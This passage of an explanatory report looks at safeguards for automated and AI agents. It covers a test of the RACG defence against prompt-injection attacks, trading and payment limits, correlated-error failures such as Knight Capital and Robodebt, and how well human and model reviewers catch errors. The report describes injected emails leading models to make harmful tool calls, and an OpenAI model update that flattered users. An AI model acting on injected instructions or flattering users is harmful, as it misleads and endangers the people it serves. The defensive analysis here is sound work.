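|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the words of the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those it could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those for the next necessary step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those that RACG allowed, with *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five arrangements. Iyer and Babu then replaced it with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon and compared the last two arrangements. All seven made the harmful call in 25% of attacks without RACG's risk rules and in none with them. With the rules, the models processed about 17% more text.

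The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks. The 25% comes from the design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut that the weaker arrangement exposed. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test setup also forced the models to choose a tool, which may have left them little chance to decline. The zero is expected, because the tool wasn't available. The study is therefore good evidence that RACG works as designed, but weak evidence of how well it would work in real offices. Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, and say that the most important missing test is one that uses somebody else's attacks.

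RACG also depends on where the required facts come from. A user's confirmation or a verified address may establish the recipient, but the text of an email must never do so. When Iyer and Babu let attacks write the required fact, the attacks' success rate rose back to 25%.

Some of the facts in their test are also weak. For example, reading an email is enough to establish that its deletion is approved. If Yue's agent had run under these rules with "clear the inbox" as its recorded goal, the delete function could have appeared once the agent had read a message. It would have stayed hidden if the goal had been to suggest what to delete.

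Finally, RACG doesn't check the details of an authorised action, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge. Once the send function appears, the model can still attach the wrong budget.

### Checks before each stock market order

Stock markets have used hard limits on automated orders for longer than most industries. An investor usually needs a broker to reach an exchange, but some brokers let clients' software send orders directly to it under the broker's identifier. By 2009 many of these orders reached the exchange without any checks, which was called naked access. One estimate was that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended the practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010.

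The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* shows why built-in limits are needed. In September 2008, shares in Google fell by as much as 93% after one market participant sent a stream of erroneous orders. The SEC also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

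The rule makes the broker responsible for the checks because the broker is already legally responsible for every trade under its identifier. With naked access, a broker might not even know what its client was trading, and some brokers simply accepted clients' assurances that they had controls. The rule requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a client in a hurry can't raise its own limits, and the limits still work if the client's software fails.

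The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) lists what the checks cover. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's software must check whether:

- the order would take the client over a preset credit limit;
- its price or size is out of line, or the client has sent too much in a short period;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order;
- the law or the broker bars the client from trading that share;
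- it comes from an authorised person or system.

Suppose the faulty program belongs to a hedge fund with a credit limit of $50 million. Each order is worth $6,000, an ordinary size, so a check on single orders lets them all through. The program sends $6 million of orders a second and reaches the credit limit in a little over eight seconds. The loss could still be large, but the orders stop at $50 million instead of $720 million. A check for duplicates or for volume over a short period might stop them sooner.

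No one could approve 1,000 orders a second, and the SEC's staff require automated checks whenever an electronic system helps to carry out a trade. They allow manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as those a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket. Circuit breakers add a further safeguard by pausing trading in a share after a sharp price move, as one did for the Washington Post Company in June 2010 after a mistaken order.

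People still have to set the limits, and they often do it badly. *Market Access Rule*, a page from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, lists common failures. Some firms set thresholds that make no sense for their business, exempt certain kinds of order from the checks, or lack procedures to make sure that temporary increases in a threshold end. An earlier FINRA page, *Market Access Controls*, describes firms that used "soft" blocks, which gave a warning but didn't stop the order. The market access rule was already in effect in 2012, when the brokerage Knight Capital suffered the losses described in the next section.

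FINRA still approves of some soft blocks, such as those that hold a suspicious order until an employee has followed written steps and recorded a reason for releasing it, with a supervisor checking those reasons separately. So even the industry that relies most on automatic limits uses human approval for exceptions.

### Signed limits on an agent's purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a comparable system for shopping, is a set of open technical rules for purchases by agents. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure login. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief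 technology officer, contrasts payments under predefined rules with ordinary payments, which a person explicitly approves each time.

AP2 records the buyer's limits in a mandate, a digital document with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work as follows:

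1. The agent drafts the limits, and a trusted screen that no language model controls shows them to the buyer. She signs them, which creates an open mandate. It names the agent's cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. When the price falls, the shop signs a document stating the item and the price. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains the hash of that document.
3. The shop checks the purchase against the buyer's limits. The company that supplies her payment details checks the payment separately before releasing them.
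4. If either check fails, the purchase stops and the agent receives an error.

The checks in step 3 must run in deterministic code, even if the shop uses AI for everything else. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. The design resembles Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, because the request carries its own permission.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a buyer can limit the shops, the payment methods, the amount of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent may buy and when a payment may go out. In the document's example, an agent pays $199 to the one permitted shop under a $200 cap, and the open mandate lasts an hour. These limits do not include a cancellation period. A buyer could set a later payment date, but this would help only if she could withdraw the mandate before then.

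A limit can also easily go wrong through confusion over units. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company wrote 20000 to mean $200 and another read the figure as dollars, the cap would rise to $20,000.

Some limits are also hard to express. In another example in the documentation, a buyer asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but it can't check "near" until someone lists the acceptable seats. If the shop isn't sure what the buyer wants, it can require her to come back and confirm.

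AP2 also relies on the agent to follow one important rule. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it doesn't buy the shoes at two shops. Because the agent may be the attacker, a careful payment company would keep its own record of used mandates. Mandates also give no protection at shops that don't support them. In UCP, a wider set of rules for online shopping, they apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support.

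### What the limits let through

The main objection is that limits stop unusual actions, but many mistakes look normal. The table applies the factory's limits of £10,000 per order and £25,000 per week to five hypothetical errors by its purchasing agent. The agent should have bought four pumps at £2,000 each.

| The agent's error | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|
| It orders 40 pumps for £80,000 | The cap on single orders blocks it |
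| It sends the pumps to an unknown warehouse | The address list blocks it |
| It repeats the £8,000 order every hour overnight | The weekly cap blocks the fourth order, after two unwanted ones |
| It orders four pumps of the wrong type from the usual supplier | None |
| It orders four pumps although a mechanic has already repaired the old ones | None |

An employee who had read the maintenance report might have caught the last two errors. Lowering the cap to £5,000 would stop them too, but it would also stop every correct order for four pumps. Staff would then probably ask for a higher cap and might get one that was too high.

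Limits are even weaker for messages. If an agent mistakenly tells a patient to halve her dose instead of keeping it the same, the message stays within the limits because it goes to an approved address, costs nothing and counts as one message. The clinic can't reliably recall it. Outlook, for instance, can recall an email only within the sender's organisation. The clinic can send a correction, but the patient may already have taken the wrong dose.

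Refusals are a problem for built-in limits because a wrong refusal usually saves the insurer money, so a spending cap would not catch it. A rate limit would prevent a faulty rule from refusing 10,000 patients in one night, but it would not help the first patient refused.

### Limiting the loss and finding the mistakes

Supporters can reply that limits only have to keep the loss small while other checks look for the mistake. The factory could have software compare each order with the maintenance records, ask a buyer to read a sample every Friday, and rely on the supplier to query an odd request. Any of these checks may miss an error for days, but under the weekly cap the agent can't spend more than £25,000 before Friday.

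These limits also help with faults that a review of only high-risk actions would miss, such as a wrong date in a refund policy that could cost a shop $200,000 overnight. If the shop normally refunds about $6,000 a day and caps the daily total at $8,000, the fault can cost at most $8,000 before someone has to look at it. The shop doesn't have to pay anyone to read individual refunds, though some customers with valid claims will have to wait until the fault is fixed.

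Built-in limits work best when the harm would come from many small losses and the owner can accept the largest total the limits allow. They work badly when a single ordinary action can do serious harm. A clinic can restrict its agent to renewing 20 prescriptions a day at the existing dose, but one of the 20 could still be a blood thinner for a patient with a new stomach ulcer. If the clinic can't accept that risk, it has to set the agent's limit for blood thinners at zero and have it draft those renewals for a doctor to sign.

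## Whether automation makes errors larger

Two systems can have the same average error rate but carry very different risks. Companies often use this rate to compare an automated system with the staff it replaces.

Suppose a pharmacy chain fills 10,000 orders a day and can choose between two programs. With the first, each order independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The second normally makes no errors, but each day there is a 1% chance that a single fault, such as a bad update to its table of doses, makes every order wrong. Both programs produce an average of 100 wrong orders a day.

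The standard deviation measures how far a day's count typically lies from that average. With *n* orders and an error chance of *p*, it is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

for the careless program. Most days bring between 80 and 120 wrong orders, and a day with 200 practically never happens. For the brittle program it is *n* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), or about 995. On 99 days in 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the other day all 10,000 orders do.

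Most real systems fall somewhere between the two. If *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two orders, the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]).

Setting *ρ* to 0 gives the careless program and setting it to 1 gives the brittle one. With *ρ* at only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100, ten times its value for independent errors. Someone comparing orders two at a time would not notice a link this weak.

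The careless program and the brittle program both average 100 errors a day, but they do equal harm only if each error does the same harm when many happen at once. If the chain's staff can phone 200 patients a day to correct wrong orders, they can correct the careless program's errors by evening. They would need 50 days to correct the errors from the brittle program's bad day, and many patients would have finished the wrong tablets by then.

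A trial can also fail to reveal the danger. The brittle program has a 37% chance of running for 100 days without an error (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and a buyer who saw that record would probably think it was the safer choice.

### What determines the loss

The spoiled day is a shared error, one fault that affects many decisions because the same rule or model made them all. Its cost is roughly

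loss = actions per hour × hours until detection × share of actions affected × harm per action.

Suppose an agent renews 60 prescriptions an hour, day and night. It misreads the units for liquid medicines, which make up 5% of renewals, and nobody notices for 48 hours. It sends out 60 × 48 × 0.05 = 144 wrong doses, and if each costs $200 to correct, the loss is $28,800. A clerk with the same misunderstanding, renewing ten prescriptions an hour over two eight-hour days, would send out eight wrong doses, at a cost of $1,600. The agent and the clerk make errors at the same rate, but the agent makes 18 times as many because it works six times as fast and three times as long.

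| Factor | Safeguard that reduces it |
|---|---|
| Actions per hour | A rate limit |
| Hours until detection | Alerts, checks on a sample, and software that compares what goes out with what came in |
| Share of actions affected | Trying each change on a small share of cases before using it on the rest |
| Harm per action | Spending caps, cancellation periods, and gates for dangerous actions |

Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the loss, so a company can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

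The four cases below all involve software that followed fixed rules. None of it used a language model.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

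Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to launch on 1 August, and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code.

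When the scheme opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. The loss averaged only about $115 per trade.

Knight had no check that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The market access rule required automatic controls of this kind.

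From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind as trading surged. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

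So the third term of the formula, the share affected, grew during the repair. The case also shows that "hours until detection" slightly understates how long losses last, because they continue until somebody stops the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

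### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a full year. According to Information Age, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt against a person if the result didn't match what they had reported.

A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for the other six months and truthfully report no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Averaging works only for people whose income barely changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

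The scheme left people to find old payslips themselves and treated the average as fact if they couldn't. A mismatch could reasonably have prompted an official to ask for payslips instead. Without officials doing that work, the welfare agency could send far more letters about mismatches. The number rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week by late 2016.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government didn't announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and it kept using averaging for everyone else.

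An appeal therefore corrected one decision and left the shared error in place. Several of the Commission's recommendations address this. It recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing first-instance decisions with legal implications and making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

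Counts of the people affected vary. Information Age reports that 526,000 received debt notices, while Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the Commission reported, spoke of 433,000 victims. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* gives the sum collected as over a billion dollars, which may be a confusion with the roughly A$1.76 billion the government had claimed. The Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. Eureka Street reports that the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million, though officials had expected it to raise A$1.7 billion.

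The software was not solely to blame, because people chose the rule, and a clerk dividing by 26 on paper would have got the same wrong answers. APRA (2024), Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, summarises the Commission's finding that the scheme didn't comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. Holmes also accused officials of dishonesty and collusion. Automation mainly increased the number of people the agency could pursue before anyone made it stop.

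### The Veterans Affairs queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lost thousands of medical orders without the knowledge of the people who placed them. In October 2020 its hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new record system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. A doctor ordering a scan or an appointment had to pick a location from a list, which included locations that the software hadn't matched to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system showed the order as successfully placed but sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff couldn't see.

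The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) counts more than 11,000 such orders by June 2021, an average of about 44 a day. The new system lacked a simple alert to the doctor. VA's old system had one and wouldn't let a doctor sign an invalid order. A VA leader compared the new system to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it.

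A radiology technician reported lost orders four days after the launch, because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found over 2,000 lost orders. But Cerner took until September 2021 to remove the unmatched locations, and until February 2022 to add an alert. Orders still went missing after that. At a meeting on 23 June 2022, the head of the records programme said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

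VA's clinicians assessed 1,286 events and identified 149 cases of harm, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue and nobody scheduled the appointment. The man later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and a hospital admitted him.

VA's Deputy Secretary disputed parts of the report. He said that human error, such as data entry mistakes, was the main reason for unfulfilled orders, and that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, shouldn't have been counted because they weren't really unfilled. He was partly right about radiology, since staff with a particular level of access could find those orders in another part of the system. Excluding them leaves 2,512 orders for other services. His claim about human error is weaker, because although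 doctors chose the wrong locations, the software offered those locations and then confirmed the orders.

The fault here produced errors far more slowly than the one at Knight, but it lasted far longer. A fault that stops something from happening is especially hard to find, because a doctor who hears nothing about an order usually assumes that someone is dealing with it.

### The overdose at UCSF

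In 2013 a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, about 39 times the right dose of Septra, an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

The error came from a default setting. According to the physician Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist asked the doctor to correct her order to 160 milligrams, or one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the software kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets, which some accounts round to 39.

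The order then passed several people and machines, including a robot that packed the tablets in place of a pharmacist. *The downsides of automating health care*, a doctor's blog post (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), contrasts this with ordering on paper, which took up to 50 steps but gave people the chance to query such a number. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed high and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode instead, and it confirmed 39 pills, according to GBH (2016).

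No rule in the software blocked an absurd dose, and the alerts that appeared didn't stop the order. Staff discovered the mistake only when the boy complained of tingling and felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

This error harmed only one patient. It was large because the safeguards shared a source and failed together, not because there were many wrong actions. The barcode check could confirm that Levitt held the tablets in the order, but it took the dose from the same order, so it couldn't confirm that the order was right. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand, but three checks that read the same wrong number may miss it every time.

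### What changes with language models

Engineers could eventually find the faulty rule in each of these systems and explain exactly which cases it affected. No single line of code in a language model produces a given mistake. The model may read a dose correctly in one referral letter and misread it in another because the second doctor wrote "od" instead of "daily".

This variation makes some errors more independent than Power Peg's. An agent that misreads one letter in a hundred because of odd wording behaves much like the careless program. But the model also works from the same instructions every time, and usually from the same templates and policies. It may misapply an ambiguous sentence about refunds to every customer whose case the sentence fits. The correlation *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, and few companies have measured it.

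ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) documents a clear case of a repeated error. The Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, used a language model to read Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts and mark those that VA could do without. It marked over 2,000. The model's output listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, so the text may often not have included the contract's value.

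The tool couldn't cancel anything itself, and VA said that its staff reviewed contracts before ending them. ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but couldn't tell how much the tool had influenced those decisions. So the case is good evidence that a model can repeat one mistake a thousand times, but weaker evidence that the mistake caused harm. A check for duplicate prices would have exposed the fault in seconds, since a thousand very different contracts are unlikely to have the same price.

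Sharing also extends beyond one organisation, because thousands of companies use models from the same few suppliers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. A fault in a popular model can affect hospitals, shops and public offices on the same day, which is a wider reach than that of a brokerage's old code, which can hurt the brokerage and its market.

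### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not avoid this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, using two public collections of exam results and a task screening job applications. In one of the collections, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would have matched a third of the time.

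Unsurprisingly, models from the same company or with the same design tended to share more errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted a measure that wouldn't confuse similarity with skill, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, in simplified form, is

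similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, the similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 would mean that they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 that they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

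By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

These results may not apply fully to ordering and approval systems, because exam questions differ from orders and insurance claims, and newer models may have different weaknesses. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for the same correct answer, which makes their mistakes look more alike than they are. Bad keys seem unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since the application-screening task also showed correlated errors. The models have learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some misunderstandings.

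### Using one model to check another

Many companies have a second model check the first model's work, because this costs much less than having a person do it. How much this helps depends on what share of the first model's mistakes the second one catches.

Suppose a company's agent processes 10,000 orders and gets 100 wrong. The company tested its checking model on orders with planted mistakes, and the checker caught 90% of them, so the company expects ten wrong orders to get through. But if 30 of the agent's 100 mistakes come from phrases that both models misunderstand, the checker misses all 30, plus 10% of the other 70. Thirty-seven wrong orders get through, nearly four times as many as expected, and the real catch rate is 63%.

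The company needs to know how often the checker is wrong when the agent is wrong. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found doesn't measure this directly, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The company can measure it by running the checker on real mistakes that customers or staff have reported. Planted mistakes will usually overstate the catch rate, because people plant mistakes that they can recognise themselves.

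Using a checking model from a different supplier helps somewhat, but giving it different information may help more. If both models read only the order, the checker has the same limitation as the barcode scanner at UCSF. A checker that also reads the patient's weight, her previous prescriptions and the manufacturer's maximum dose may catch errors that aren't visible in the order alone. Fixed rules can stop some errors without a model. A rule rejecting any order for more than ten tablets of Septra at once would have stopped Garcia's overdose, however many systems had confirmed the order.

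### What people get wrong

None of this shows that a company should keep people doing the work, because people are often worse than the software on average, and their decisions vary in ways that nobody sees. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an experiment at an insurance company in which underwriters separately priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Two customers with identical risks could unknowingly pay very different premiums depending on which underwriter handled their case.

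Wachter draws a moderate lesson from the overdose. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls illegible prescriptions and charts that only one person could read at a time. He objects to badly designed software, and admires Boeing's engineers, who had pilots spend thousands of hours testing a cockpit before it went into use.

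People also make shared errors. A hospital can train all its nurses from a manual with a wrong dose in it, and a manager can tell forty clerks to misapply a rule. Staff sometimes notice that a rule produces absurd results, as Levitt did, but she didn't act on her doubt. Robodebt continued for years despite warnings from staff and critics.

Software has another advantage once someone finds the fault, because its records can show every case affected. Cerner's service desk could list over 2,000 lost orders within a day of the first complaint. A hospital whose clerks had lost 2,000 paper forms would have had to search for them or wait for patients to phone. The Australian government could identify the debts that relied on averaging, and in 2020 it decided to reduce them to zero. OpenAI could also replace a faulty model for everyone at once, whereas retraining forty clerks takes weeks and some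 will forget what they were taught.

These advantages have limits. Someone must want to make the correction, and in Australia that took years. The system must also have kept useful records. For a language model, these include the exact text it received and the version that processed it, since a later version may not repeat the mistake. A correction that reaches every server at once can also make things worse, as it did at Knight. Correcting an error also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, such as the months a veteran spent waiting for treatment.

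Automation can lower the average number of errors while making the worst days much worse. Suppose human staff get 2% of a chain's 10,000 daily orders wrong, with each mistake independent of the others, for about 200 mistakes a day. An automated system normally gets 0.5% wrong, or 50 a day, but once in 1,000 days an update spoils all 10,000 orders. Those rare failures add an average of ten mistakes a day, bringing the system's average to 60. On the day of a bad update, it makes 50 times as many mistakes as human staff make on a normal day.

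The chain can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by holding back each update until people have checked some of the orders it produces. If an update makes every order wrong, checking one is enough to reveal the problem. If it makes only 2% of orders wrong, say those for children, someone has to check about 150 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad order. The checker also has to recognise that order as wrong when it looks much like the others.

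## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

How well an approval gate protects people depends on the share of errors its reviewers catch. Nobody seems to have published this rate for reviewers of agents that place drug orders or settle insurance claims. In studies of doctors checking AI-drafted messages and of people approving a coding agent's commands, the reviewers missed most of the errors.

### Doctors checking drafted messages

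Biro and colleagues published the closest experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

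In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each error in the AI-drafted replies to patients, and on average a physician missed two-thirds of the errors. Only five physicians addressed a child's symptoms, and only one corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

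Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the content.

The experiment was small and used fictional patients. Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which is probably far more than a clinic would tolerate. People find rare errors harder to spot, so the physicians may have caught a larger share of the errors than they would at work.

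An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), suggested that doctors adopt the judgements in a draft as well as its wording. Six cancer specialists in Boston answered questions from invented patients themselves, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. In 11 of 156 assessments, the specialists judged that a draft risked severe harm, and in one that it risked death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the case was.

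The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the specialists' own replies. The drafts gave more general education than the specialists did unaided, and less often told patients to come in for an examination. Agreement between specialists rose from 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is welcome if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, several specialists may send the same mistake, and a second opinion from a colleague who started from the same draft is little help. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many of the dangerous drafts survived editing, so a catch rate can't be calculated from their study.

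Doctors in real clinics seem warier than those in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports adoption of about 20% in earlier work, with no notable time savings. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts could add editing work.

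But a doctor may discard a draft because it is long-winded, without noticing that it is wrong. Low use may also be temporary. As drafts improve, doctors will probably send more of them unchanged, and they will have less practice finding the errors that remain.

### What a catch rate means for 1,000 drafts

Suppose a clinic's agent drafts 1,000 messages a day and ten of them (1%) are wrong. The table compares reviewers with different catch rates, assuming they never stop a correct draft.

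| Catch rate | Wrong drafts stopped each day | Wrong drafts sent each day | Wrong drafts sent in a year | Share of all drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 3,650 | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 2,555 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 365 | 99.1% |

A reviewer with a 30% catch rate, close to that of Biro's physicians, lets through seven times as many errors as one with a 90% catch rate. Their approval rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the clinic could hardly use those rates to tell them apart. Utah's figures on how often physicians agree with Doctronic's renewals have the same weakness.

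Adding weak reviewers reduces errors slowly. If each one independently catches 30% of the errors, a second reviewer cuts the wrong drafts that get through from seven a day to 4.9, and the clinic needs seven reviewers in sequence to do better than one who catches 90%. In practice it would need more, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors; 15 of the 20 physicians in Biro's study missed the ketoacidosis.

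A low catch rate also means that fewer actions are worth reviewing. The earlier calculation for a company's payments used a catch rate of 70%, which made a $2 review worthwhile for payments above about $571. If reviewers catch only one in three errors, the threshold rises to $1,200. Reviewing the $40,000 payments would still save many times what it costs, but the company should expect most of the wrong ones to go through.

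### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with a related problem for decades. Their software warns doctors when a drug they order may interact with another or trigger an allergy, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

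Many of those overrides are sensible, for instance when a patient has taken both drugs for years. At an American teaching hospital studied by Nanji and colleagues (2018), doctors overrode about 73% of the warnings on allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate and the rest inappropriate.

Approval gates have much in common with software alerts, even though the doctor is now checking the software rather than being checked by it. Both require a busy person to stop for the few requests that matter among many that don't. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. So each needless request may weaken a reviewer's response to the next one.

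### Refusals signed in batches at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of America's largest insurers, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which uses fixed rules and no language model. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

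Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In one internal document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

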